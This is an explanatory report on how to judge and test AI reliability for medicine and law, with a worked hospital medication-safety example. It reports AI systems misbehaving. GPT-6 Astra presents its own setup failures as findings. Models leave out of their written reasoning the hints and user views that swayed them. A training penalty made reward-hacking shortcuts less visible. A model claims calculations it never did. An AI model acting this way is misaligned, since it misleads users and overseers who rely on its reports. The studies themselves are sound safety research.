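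Hong (2026) tested six of the newest models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November. None met the standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, yet the two score about the same on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks. A buyer relying on the index would have had no reason to expect a 17-point gap.

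A score of 65% doesn't mean a model can do 65% of the job, because the points it earns may be the easy ones. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Most of the work on such a task may be sound, but a reader who trusted the conclusion would be badly misled. Hong and colleagues also found that models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on those requiring judgement. Even with many examples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

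The tests cover one small organisation, whose staff wrote and graded them. Epoch also removes tasks once models master them. For example, it removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and it now partly automates that step. The finding that no model met the standard on any remaining task is therefore weaker evidence of the models' limits than it seems.

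These failures occurred when models worked alone, and a person who corrects the output may still save time. But someone has to find the mistakes first, and the models are poorly suited to that, since Hong found that they ranked their own output above better work by people.

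## Can a user check the grounds of an answer?

A wrong answer does little harm if the user catches it in time, so it matters how easily users can check answers. The "grounds" of an answer can mean either what caused the model to give it or the evidence that it is true. An answer can be supported by evidence even if the model reached it unreliably. For example, a model may guess a court deadline correctly, and an adviser can still confirm it by counting the days on a calendar. A user can learn about the cause from the model's written reasoning and internal computation, and can get evidence from cited sources and formal proofs. Users usually need evidence, but a patient who can't judge the evidence for a diagnosis may have little to rely on except the model's explanation.

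### What written reasoning leaves out

Written reasoning is faithful if it accurately reports the factors that influenced the answer. It can be persuasive, and even correct, without being faithful. Researchers usually don't know the true factors, so they introduce one themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question twice, once plainly and once with a hint that favours a wrong option. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), one hint is a statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C, and another is code that appears to grade the reply. If the model switches to the option the hint favours, the hint probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

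Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of experiment in 2023. The models they tested followed suggested answers, or patterns in the position of the right answers, and wrote explanations that mentioned neither. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models. When a hint had changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so users can't take length as a sign that an explanation is complete.

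*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the experiment with 12 open models and found rates of mentioning the hint from 39.7% to 89.9%. The model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its number of parameters did. When the hint was an answer suggested by the user, the models mentioned it in only 53.9% of the cases where it had worked. A keyword search found mentions of hints in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, though a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway. A user who sees only the final answer is therefore much less likely to learn about the hint.

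These percentages depend on the method used to decide whether a hint has been mentioned. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A small difference between two models therefore means little.

Models that work as agents also pick up influences from emails, notes and web pages. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, along with signs of the user's own views. They measured how often the answer followed those views and how often the reasoning then recorded a decision to tailor it. The share of all answers that follow the user's views without any such record is

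unrecorded = followed × (1 − recorded)

Suppose half of a model's answers are tailored to the user's views. If the decision to tailor them appears in the reasoning in 80% of those cases, 10% of all answers are tailored without any record of it. That figure rises to 35% if the decision appears in only 30% of those cases.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the same text came from a tool, such as an email search, than from the user's message. The gap ranged from 8 points for GLM 5.2 to 77 points for OLMo 3.1 with 32 billion parameters. Reasoning was also less complete when the model had to infer the user's views from raw emails or browsing history. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. A language model did the scoring. A second language model gave higher rates for every model but confirmed the main pattern. An assistant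 with access to a lawyer's inbox could therefore slant a memo towards the lawyer's known opinions without showing it in its reasoning.

### Explanations in medicine

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), misleading hints also substantially lowered the accuracy of three closed models on medical questions, and two of the models almost never mentioned the hints' influence. Doctors saw some differences in quality between the models' explanations, but members of the public rated them all about equally good, so a patient can't be expected to spot an unfaithful explanation by reading it.

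A more direct test removes steps from the reasoning to see whether the answer changes. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes an experiment by Afolabi and colleagues in which only about 10% of the steps changed the model's answer when removed one at a time. Removing a step improved answers about as often as it harmed them. The review takes this as a sign that much of the reasoning was justification after the fact. That is plausible, but reasoning often repeats itself, so removing a step that matters can leave the answer unchanged if another step contains the same information.

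A correct answer can come with an unfaithful explanation, meaning one that doesn't reflect how the model reached the answer. On 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that correct answers often had less faithful explanations than wrong ones. This may be because a model can recall a familiar diagnosis without needing the steps it writes down. Such an explanation does no harm while the diagnosis is right, but it could mislead a doctor who relies on it to decide whether the same diagnosis fits a slightly different patient.

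### When training changes what the reasoning mentions

Developers can accidentally make a model's reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that penalised a model for taking shortcuts, meaning solutions that earn the reward without doing the task as intended. By mistake, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

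If these figures all describe the same shortcuts, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4/11.2 ≈ 4.1). Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought its behaviour was improving. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. Google gives it as an example of why the company doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

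Even at the end of that run, the reasoning still mentioned nearly two thirds of the shortcuts. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention hints significantly more often than ordinary models. Written reasoning is therefore worth reading for signs of trouble. For instance, OpenAI learned from a model's chain of thought that GPT-5.2 had prior knowledge of a SWE-bench task. But reasoning that looks sound is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

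### Does the source exist, and does it support the claim?

A citation lets a user check the evidence without relying on the model's account of how it reached the answer. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes citations to sources that don't exist from citations to real sources that don't support the claim. Between 3% and 13% of the web addresses that the tested systems cited did not exist. For the second problem, the paper quotes another benchmark, on which the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with web search.

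The paper points out that tests of support usually assume the source exists, which makes citations look more reliable than they are. If the support rates apply only to pages that exist, about 91% of citations would pass both checks at best (0.97 × 0.94) and 68% at worst (0.87 × 0.78). These are rough estimates because the rates come from different tests. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) mentions worse estimates from recent research, which found hallucinated citations at rates of 11% to 57% across commercial models. Because the range is so wide, a buyer needs a figure for the particular product, measured with the search setting they will use.

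Stronger models seem to fail in a different way. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examined research systems in which several agents gather material and another, the orchestrator, assembles the report. In the system with smaller models, agents at every stage made claims that no source supported. In the two systems with stronger models, the most common failure was a citation error by the orchestrator, such as leaving out a source or citing one that covers only part of the claim. Such a claim may well be true, but the reader can't trace it. HalluHard showed a similar pattern once the models could search the web.

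Opening a link takes seconds, while finding the relevant passage in a long judgment or clinical guideline can take much longer. A short quotation with a page number makes the second check quicker, because the user can search for the exact words. Even a citation that passes both checks may not be enough to support the answer, because a later court may have overruled the case or the model may have left out a trial that found the opposite. The user has to search independently to rule these out, which uses up some of the time the model saved.

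### Tracing the computation inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to find out how a model produces an answer by examining its internal activity instead of relying on its explanation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used a method called circuit tracing on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Individual units in a neural network usually have many unrelated roles, so the team trained a more readable substitute for part of the model. This substitute has 30 million "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable concept such as Texas or a rhyme. For a given prompt, the team graphed which features influenced which others on the way to the answer.

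The graph describes the substitute model, so the researchers test it by changing the original model's internal activity. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the original model seemed to go from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step.

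Tracing has also revealed explanations that don't match the computation. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but learned to do it separately. The explanation describes a correct way to add, so checking it wouldn't reveal the mismatch.

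The results were more worrying on a harder problem. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no internal trace of it. When the prompt hinted at the answer, Claude sometimes worked backwards, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted value.

The same research offers a possible mechanism for hallucination. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, declining to answer is the default, and features that respond to familiar names switch that default off. If a name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person, these features can still switch the default off, and the model produces a fabricated answer. This would fit Fan and colleagues' finding that models decline to answer more often about made-up papers and artworks than about obscure real ones.

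Circuit tracing is far from routine use. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then saw only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work, and a reasoning model may write thousands of words before it answers. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models don't have.

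Automation has begun to reduce this work. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group the features, which people usually do by hand. The groups included the intermediate step for 97 of 100 prompts similar to the question about Dallas. But these questions are very simple, and *ADAG* (2026) still describes interpreting circuits as an ad hoc process that requires extensive analysis by researchers.

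Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether three other interpretability tools help predict a model's behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript from a smaller model and asked whether an edit to the prompt would change what the smaller model did. Access to the tools didn't improve Opus's predictions. The tools usually detected both the edited concept and the behaviour, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers had trained a hidden quirk into a model. Tools that can find planted quirks may therefore not help with the ordinary mistakes that users meet.

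Editing the prompt and running it again proved a practical way to find what caused an answer. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code that picks a random number. In 26 of 30 runs, it said the code returned values from 2 to 9, when the true range was 2 to 11. When the researchers renamed the code's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 runs, so the misleading names had evidently caused it. A full investigation, with 5 to 15 such edits, cost about one or two dollars. Users can do a simple version by deleting their own suspected diagnosis from a question and seeing whether the answer changes. This can show that the suggestion swayed the model, but not which answer is right.

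### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a user can sometimes accept an answer without trusting the model at all. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1999 about a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem gives a list of conditions, each of the form "this or this or this", and asks whether some way of setting n variables to true or false satisfies them all. The hypothesis says that there is a constant c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least

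2^(c·n)

As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, OpenAI's algorithm needs, apart from a less important factor, at most

2^(K · n · log log n / √(log n))

where K is a constant. Dividing the exponent by n leaves K · log log n / √(log n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. It therefore eventually falls below any c, and the hypothesis is false.

OpenAI published the proof both as a paper and in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that lets a computer check every step. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that computer code was correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). A small core program accepts a step only if it follows from the definitions and earlier steps by fixed logical rules, no matter who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician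 who works on Lean, told Fortune (2026) that language models tend to fill gaps in a proof with plausible text. A human reader might miss such a gap on page 90, but Lean rejects it.

This works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The model that found the proof can be unreliable and its reasoning unfaithful, since an incorrect proof fails the check. Nobody needs to understand the whole argument before accepting the result. Anthropic's refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), also has a Lean proof, and its web page labels the text as mainly AI-generated, with human understanding of "some parts".

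*Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that people still have to check that the formal statement says what it was meant to say. For example, suppose a and b are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for these numbers, so it will accept a proof that a − b is never negative. The proof is valid, but a reader thinking of ordinary subtraction would draw a false conclusion from it. People also have to check that the proof adds no assumptions of its own, because Lean permits them.

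Statements about computing time need particular care, because if a formal definition let an algorithm do unlimited work in a single step, it would be easy but meaningless to prove that a method for 3-SAT is "fast". Realistic definitions take a lot of work to use. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) gives the example of showing that a computer can combine a few strings of bits in a reasonable time. The blog's earlier human-readable proof left this step out because it is so obvious, but it is very complicated to write in Lean.

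A Lean proof may also cover less than the paper it accompanies. OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly weaker limit on the running time than the paper gives. The weaker limit is still enough to refute the hypothesis, but Lean hasn't checked the paper's exact formula. Partly for this reason, people kept studying the result after the Lean check. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and OpenAI arranged for three specialists, including the two who proposed the hypothesis, to verify and study the work. People must still check the statement and its definitions, but this is manageable because they are usually far shorter than the proof.

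### Why medicine and law rarely have such a checker

The proof checker Lean can establish that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but most disputes in medicine and law are about the assumptions. Suppose a tenant receives a letter on 3 March that allows 21 days from receipt to appeal. A simple program can confirm that the last day is 24 March, but it can't confirm that the letter arrived on 3 March or that the 21-day rule applies to this kind of case. A program can check that a dose matches a patient's recorded weight, but not that a nurse recorded the weight correctly.

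Some questions have no agreed formal statement. A judge may have to decide whether a landlord acted reasonably, and no list of definitions settles the answer in advance. A diagnosis depends on observations that may be incomplete and on probabilities that differ between groups of patients, so two competent doctors can disagree without either making an error in logic.

Parts of an answer can still be made checkable. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues that translates a question into a program and runs it. Because the program produces the answer, its steps are a faithful account of the calculation. But if a model does the translation, someone has to check the translation too, just as someone has to check a formal statement in Lean. The method doesn't extend to open-ended questions that can't be translated into symbols.

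A person with the relevant training checks the rest of the answer by examining the evidence. Yona and colleagues warn that this becomes harder as models' outputs grow more sophisticated. A lawyer needs more time to check a longer legal memo, whereas a longer proof only adds work for the computer that runs Lean.

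## What should be tested before a high-stakes deployment?

Answers in medicine and law rarely come with a proof that a computer can check, so an organisation has to find out in advance how often a system will be wrong and how much harm its errors will do. The twelve steps below would suit most high-stakes uses. The running example is an invented group of hospitals that wants an assistant to read each patient's medication list and warn the pharmacist about dangerous drug interactions. For instance, warfarin, which prevents blood clots, can cause severe bleeding when taken with certain antibiotics.

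Official guidance covers part of this work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), which comes from nine countries and the EU, covers automatically graded tests but not tests of agents, studies of human users or the interpretation of results. In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft on similar tests, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The agency calls such guidance preliminary and asks readers which practices are established and which are still emerging. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), also a draft, offers a four-stage method for designing tests around an organisation's own goals.

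| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the use, the users and the harmful errors | Established for medical devices and in engineering |
| 2. Set a tolerable rate for each error | Established in aviation; no agreed figures for language models |
| 3. Sample realistic cases, including rare ones | Established in medical research |
| 4. Test the exact system | Established in engineering |
| 5. Repeat runs and vary the wording | Official AI guidance recommends repeats; required consistency scores are a proposal |
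| 6. Score with a stated penalty for errors | Some exams do this; a proposal for language models |
| 7. Validate the grader | Official AI guidance recommends it |
| 8. Compare with current practice | Established in medicine |
| 9. Run a trial with real users | Established in medicine |
| 10. Release in stages | Common in software |
| 11. Monitor | Established for medical devices; methods for language models are still developing |
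| 12. Retest after every model change | Established in engineering |

### Harmful errors and tolerable rates

According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, a claim that a system is reliable needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence. For the conditions of use, the hospitals might specify adult patients, English-language records, and trained pharmacists who make the final decision. Tests under those conditions would provide little evidence of how reliable the assistant is for children or for patients who use it at home.

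The hospitals would also list the errors that matter and set a limit for each. The figures here are only examples.

| Error | Likely consequence | Tolerable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a dangerous interaction | Serious injury or death | Under 1 in 1,000 dangerous interactions |
| Giving the wrong reason or remedy | A harmful change of treatment | Under 1 in 100 correct alarms |
| Warning about a harmless combination | Pharmacists start to ignore warnings | Under 1 in 5 warnings |

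ISO 14971, the international standard on risk in medical devices, defines risk as a combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Suppose the hospitals see 20,000 dangerous interactions a year. At the limit of 1 in 1,000, the assistant would miss 20 of them. If pharmacists caught half of those, 10 would reach patients. The hospitals have to decide whether that is acceptable, which depends partly on how many interactions they miss today.

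One overall score would hide the differences between these errors. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested a system on patients of Britain's National Health Service. The system flagged all 206 patients who had a significant prescribing problem, but it identified the problem fully correctly in only 58.7% of them and partly correctly in the rest. Such a system might work well for a pharmacist who investigates each warning but not for one who simply follows its advice.

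Aviation has much stricter limits. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion hours without such an error, or more than 340,000 years of flying for a single aircraft. Aviation engineers therefore also analyse the design, which isn't an option with a language model. If the hospitals need a rate far below 1 in 1,000, they will need a second safeguard, such as conventional software that looks up drug pairs in a database. If that software caught nine in ten of the assistant's misses, the rate would fall to 1 in 10,000. But the hospitals would have to measure the share it catches on the misses themselves, because the two systems may fail on the same unusual drugs.

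### How many cases, and which ones

Let p be the true rate of dangerous errors and n the number of independent test cases. The chance of seeing no errors is

(1 − p)^n

An assistant that makes dangerous errors at a rate of 1 in 1,000 has about a 5% chance of making none in 3,000 cases. So if the assistant makes no dangerous error in 3,000 test cases, the hospitals can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below 1 in 1,000. "95% confidence" means that a system at or above that rate would pass the test at most 5% of the time.

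A test can also allow one error. The chance of seeing at most one is

(1 − p)^n + n · p · (1 − p)^(n − 1)

which falls to 5% at about 4,700 cases. The larger test is also fairer to good systems, as the last column shows.

| Errors allowed | Cases needed | Chance that a system with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 92% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 97% |

If no errors are allowed, a system with one-tenth of the maximum acceptable error rate would still fail the test about one time in four. Calculating this probability in advance is called power analysis, and the International Network recommends it for choosing the number of test items. The hospitals must also fix the number of allowed errors before they start. If they plan for 3,000 cases but extend the test to 4,700 after seeing one error, a system with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000 has nearly an 8% chance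 of passing instead of 5%.

The limit concerns dangerous interactions, so each of the 3,000 cases has to contain one. If 2% of medication lists contain such an interaction, a random sample of 3,000 lists would include only about 60. Catching all 60 would show only that the miss rate is below about 5%. Even with 206 patients, the NHS study's 95% confidence interval allows for a miss rate of up to 1.8%, 18 times the hospitals' limit.

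The hospitals could search old records for 4,700 dangerous lists using their existing interaction software, but this would miss any interaction the software doesn't recognise. They should also add cases from incident reports and from lists that pharmacists have reviewed by hand.

Tests also need lists from patients who require no intervention, in realistic proportions. The NHS system wrongly flagged 12 of 71 such patients (16.9%). Even so, 94.5% of its flags were correct, because about three quarters of the patients in the study had a problem. If only 2% of patients had a problem, the same system would wrongly flag about 17 of every 100 lists, and only about 11% of its flags would be correct.

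Rare cases need their own sample. If 30 of the test patients have had a transplant and the assistant makes no mistakes on them, its true error rate for transplant patients could still be almost 10%. Engineers also use accelerated testing, which concentrates on the conditions where failure is most likely, such as very long lists or records with missing doses. This finds faults quickly but exaggerates the overall error rate. If long lists make up half of the test but a tenth of real work, their error rate should have a weight of only a tenth in the overall estimate.

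### The exact system

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* treats evidence as valid only for the configuration that produced it. For the hospitals, the configuration includes the model version, its instructions, its reasoning effort, the drug database it searches and the software that passes it the patient's record. Even a request for a friendlier tone counts as a change, because it can raise error rates, as Ibrahim and colleagues found in their tests.

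The International Network warns that a model's abilities can also differ materially depending on which company runs it, for example because one provider stores the parameters less precisely to save memory. It advises testers to record the provider along with the model version and all settings.

The hospitals will probably adjust the instructions until the assistant works well. They have to do this on different cases from the ones in the final test, or they will fit the instructions to the test. The International Network calls failing to separate the two sets of cases one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five cases for a first look, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. With that split, a final test of 4,700 cases would need at least 15,000 cases in all, but the Network adds that the number of tuning cases matters more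 than their percentage. A few hundred may well be enough.

### Repeated runs are not new cases

Running 300 cases ten times each is easier than collecting 3,000 different cases, but the 3,000 answers it produces give much less information. If the assistant doesn't recognise a brand name, it will miss the interaction on all ten runs of a case that includes it. If none of the 300 cases includes that brand, repeating them won't reveal the problem.

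A standard formula from survey statistics gives the equivalent number of independent cases. With n cases and m runs of each, it is

n · m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where ρ measures how closely the results for a single case resemble one another. If ρ is 0, the runs are independent and the hospitals do have 3,000 cases. If it is 0.5, they have the equivalent of about 545. If every case always succeeds or always fails, ρ is 1 and they have 300, enough to show only that the error rate is below 1%. Strong models seem to be near this end, since GPT-6.2 Astra nearly always passed or nearly always failed a given prompt on Humanity's First Exam. Near-copies cause the same trouble. A thousand patients who all take warfarin with the same antibiotic say little about other drugs.

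NIST's *New Report* distinguishes two kinds of accuracy in its summary of statistical guidance from February 2026. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on one fixed set of questions. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions, and estimates of it are less certain because the set could have contained different questions. Using 22 models and three benchmarks, NIST found that two models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. The hospitals need to know generalised accuracy because they care about future patients.

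Running a few hundred cases ten times each is still useful, because it will show where the assistant gives different answers to the same question. Some of these runs should also change the order of the drugs, swap brand names for generic ones or include common misspellings. Rabanser and colleagues propose that organisations require a minimum consistency score before they move an agent from a pilot to full use, but there is no agreed minimum.

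### Scoring the answers and checking the grader

The assistant should be able to say that it can't tell and refer the list to the pharmacist to check by hand. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* counts such a referral as a success when the system lacks the information it needs. A referral could score 0, a correct answer 1 and a missed interaction −L. Under the rule Kalai and colleagues propose, requiring 99.9% confidence sets the penalty at L = 0.999/0.001 = 999. The hospitals would also need to limit referrals, for instance to 5% of lists, so that the assistant can't pass by referring everything. Stating the penalty in the prompt may not change the model's behaviour, as Moon found with small models, so the test has to check whether it does.

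Pharmacists can't easily read thousands of answers, so the hospitals may use a second language model as the grader. The International Network recommends checking such graders against human judgements on a representative sample. This check is not enough for rare errors. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, a grader that passes every answer will agree with the pharmacists 99.9% of the time. A sample of 200 answers would probably contain no dangerous errors.

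A better check is to plant errors. Suppose pharmacists write 300 dangerously wrong answers, mix them in with the real ones, and find that the grader catches 240. It therefore detects a share s = 0.8 of such errors, and a test in which it reports none needs about

3/(p · s)

cases, or 3,750 instead of 3,000. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the true number could be higher. The pharmacists should also read every answer that the grader marks as dangerous, since some of these alarms will be false.

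For commoner errors, such as a wrong remedy, a human sample can correct the grader's average. The corrected score is

grader's average on all answers + (human average − grader's average on the sample)

If the grader passes 95% of a sample in which pharmacists pass 92%, its pass rate on that sample is 3 percentage points too high. Subtracting those 3 points from its 96% pass rate on all answers gives a corrected figure of 93%. Prediction-powered inference, which the International Network mentions, builds on this idea and also calculates the remaining uncertainty.

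The human answers need checking too. Two pharmacists should judge each case independently, and a third should settle disagreements. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped the faulty τ-bench tasks, the models' measured calibration improved.

### Keeping the test and the model secret

When a hospital tests a commercial model, the company that runs the model receives the test cases, which could end up in training data. A contract can forbid this, but it could still happen by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. The hospital could instead run the model on its own computers, but developers rarely hand over the parameters of their best models.

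In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced double-blind tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in which the evaluators couldn't see the model's parameters and Google couldn't see the prompts (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). One evaluator was AVERI, a research institute that used unreleased prompts from the engineering consortium MLCommons. The other was Singapore's AI safety institute, which used its own prompts (OpenMined, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*).

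The method relies on an enclave, a protected area of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory. It works roughly like this:

1. One party starts the enclave on a cloud service. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privileges.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of all the software running in the enclave. Each party compares it with the fingerprint of the software it expects.
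3. The developer uploads the model, the evaluator uploads the prompts, and both approve the code that will run. Either may hide parts of its code, provided that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
4. The model answers the prompts inside the enclave, the evaluator receives the results, and the enclave shuts down.

According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud provider and the chip maker would normally have to work together to break the secrecy, unless someone finds a flaw in the hardware or software. In this pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud service, so the evaluators' secrecy depended on chips and software that even Google couldn't bypass.

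This was an important advance on a 2024 trial, which used the small public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public dataset. It shows that the method can work, but it doesn't show that a model is accurate, because the Singapore prompts tested whether the model would produce harmful content. A secret test can still have poor questions, and the model may still recognise it as a test because it reads the prompts. A buyer would also want evidence that the model in the enclave is the one used in the commercial service.

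In NIST's simpler approach, a trusted third party holds the questions. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a voluntary programme, launched in July 2026, that tests models on data their developers can't see. The programme starts with models that process images and text in quantum science, genomics and public safety video. NIST warns that early results may not predict performance in other uses. An easier option for the hospitals' first test is to use recent, unpublished patient records with identifying details removed.

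### Current practice, and a trial with pharmacists

A model with a low error rate is an improvement only if current practice has a higher one. In *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025), pharmacists correctly answered 83.3% to 90.2% of single-choice questions on reviewing prescriptions, depending on their seniority. The best model, Grok 4, scored 94.1%, while a smaller one, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, scored 62.7%. Exam questions leave out most of what pharmacists do at work, including phoning the doctor, so hospitals need to run their own comparison of models and pharmacists.

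Both sides should judge the same cases, because then only the disagreements matter. Suppose that, on 1,000 cases, the assistant is right and current practice wrong on 30, and the reverse is true on 12. A standard test, McNemar's, gives

(30 − 12)²/(30 + 12) ≈ 7.7

which is above 3.84, the usual cut-off for a difference that chance would produce less than 5% of the time. The 958 cases on which both were right or both wrong don't enter the calculation.

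The hospitals would be choosing between pharmacists with the assistant and pharmacists without it. Even an excellent assistant may do harm if pharmacists stop checking for themselves, and they may also ignore its warnings. Only a trial can show whether these problems occur. In the Oxford study, people using chatbots did far worse than the chatbots alone.

A cautious trial begins with a silent phase, in which the assistant reads real lists as they arrive but the pharmacists don't see its warnings, so it can't affect patients. This reveals problems such as badly scanned records. Next, the hospitals assign wards at random to work with or without the assistant and compare the errors that reach patients. DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for small, early live studies of AI that supports clinical decisions, and CONSORT-AI is one for randomised trials. Under CONSORT-AI, researchers should state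 which version of the system they used and how they analysed its errors.

General AI testing has also begun to include people. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), a report on a NIST pilot, describes methods including field testing, annotating users' dialogues and giving testers questionnaires.

### Release, monitoring and retesting

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* recommends limiting early use to tasks where a person confirms the result. The hospitals might start with one site that sees 500 dangerous interactions in the first few months. If a fault that the tests didn't reveal makes the assistant miss 1 in 100, the site should expect about five misses and will almost certainly have at least one. If the assistant misses 1 in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that the site will have no misses. A first stage can expose a serious fault before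 the assistant reaches other sites, but it can't confirm a low error rate.

Monitoring has to count uses as well as failures. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* illustrates this with self-driving cars in California from late 2017 to late 2019. Waymo recorded 224 disengagements, in which a car left autonomous mode, and Zoox recorded 58. But Waymo's cars drove much further, so their rate was 0.083 disengagements per 1,000 miles, while Zoox's was 0.593, about seven times as high. The apparent decline in Waymo's rate over time was too small to distinguish from chance once the analysis allowed for variation in the monthly figures.

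Missed interactions are especially hard to monitor because nobody sees a warning that the assistant didn't give. If 2% of lists are dangerous and the assistant misses 1 in 1,000 of those, it misses one in every 50,000 lists overall, and random checks would hardly ever find it. The hospitals would do better to start with patients who suffered bleeding or another typical harm and check what the assistant had said about their drugs. Random checks are still useful for more common faults, such as false alarms. NIST has used workshops and a literature review to identify current practices and challenges in this area, which suggests that the methods are far from settled.

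Each change to the model, its instructions or the drug database then calls for a retest. The hospitals can run the old and new versions on the same cases and study the ones where they differ. Reusing cases has a price, though. Suppose the hospitals try 20 versions, each with a true error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000. Each has a 5% chance of passing, so if their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

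1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Different versions will make some of the same errors, which lowers this figure but does not remove the danger. The hospitals should therefore replace some of the cases regularly and reserve others for final decisions.

### Can testing keep up with new models?

Developers replace their models every few months, often before a randomised trial could finish.

The hospitals wouldn't have to repeat most of the work, however. They can reuse the list of harmful errors, the limits, the cases and the planted errors, and computers can run 4,700 cases in hours. A new version could go through the case tests and a few weeks of silent use. The hospitals would repeat the trial only if the assistant's role changed, for example if it began to approve prescriptions without a pharmacist. The US Food and Drug Administration already accepts a similar arrangement for medical devices that use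 AI. A manufacturer can submit a plan that describes future changes and the tests each one must pass, and then make those changes without a new application.

This compromise assumes that pharmacists will use the new version as they used the old one, but more persuasive writing could make them less careful, and the case tests wouldn't show it. The hospitals can also stay with the version they have tested, at least until the developer withdraws it. The newest model is worth the extra testing only if its advantages matter for this job.

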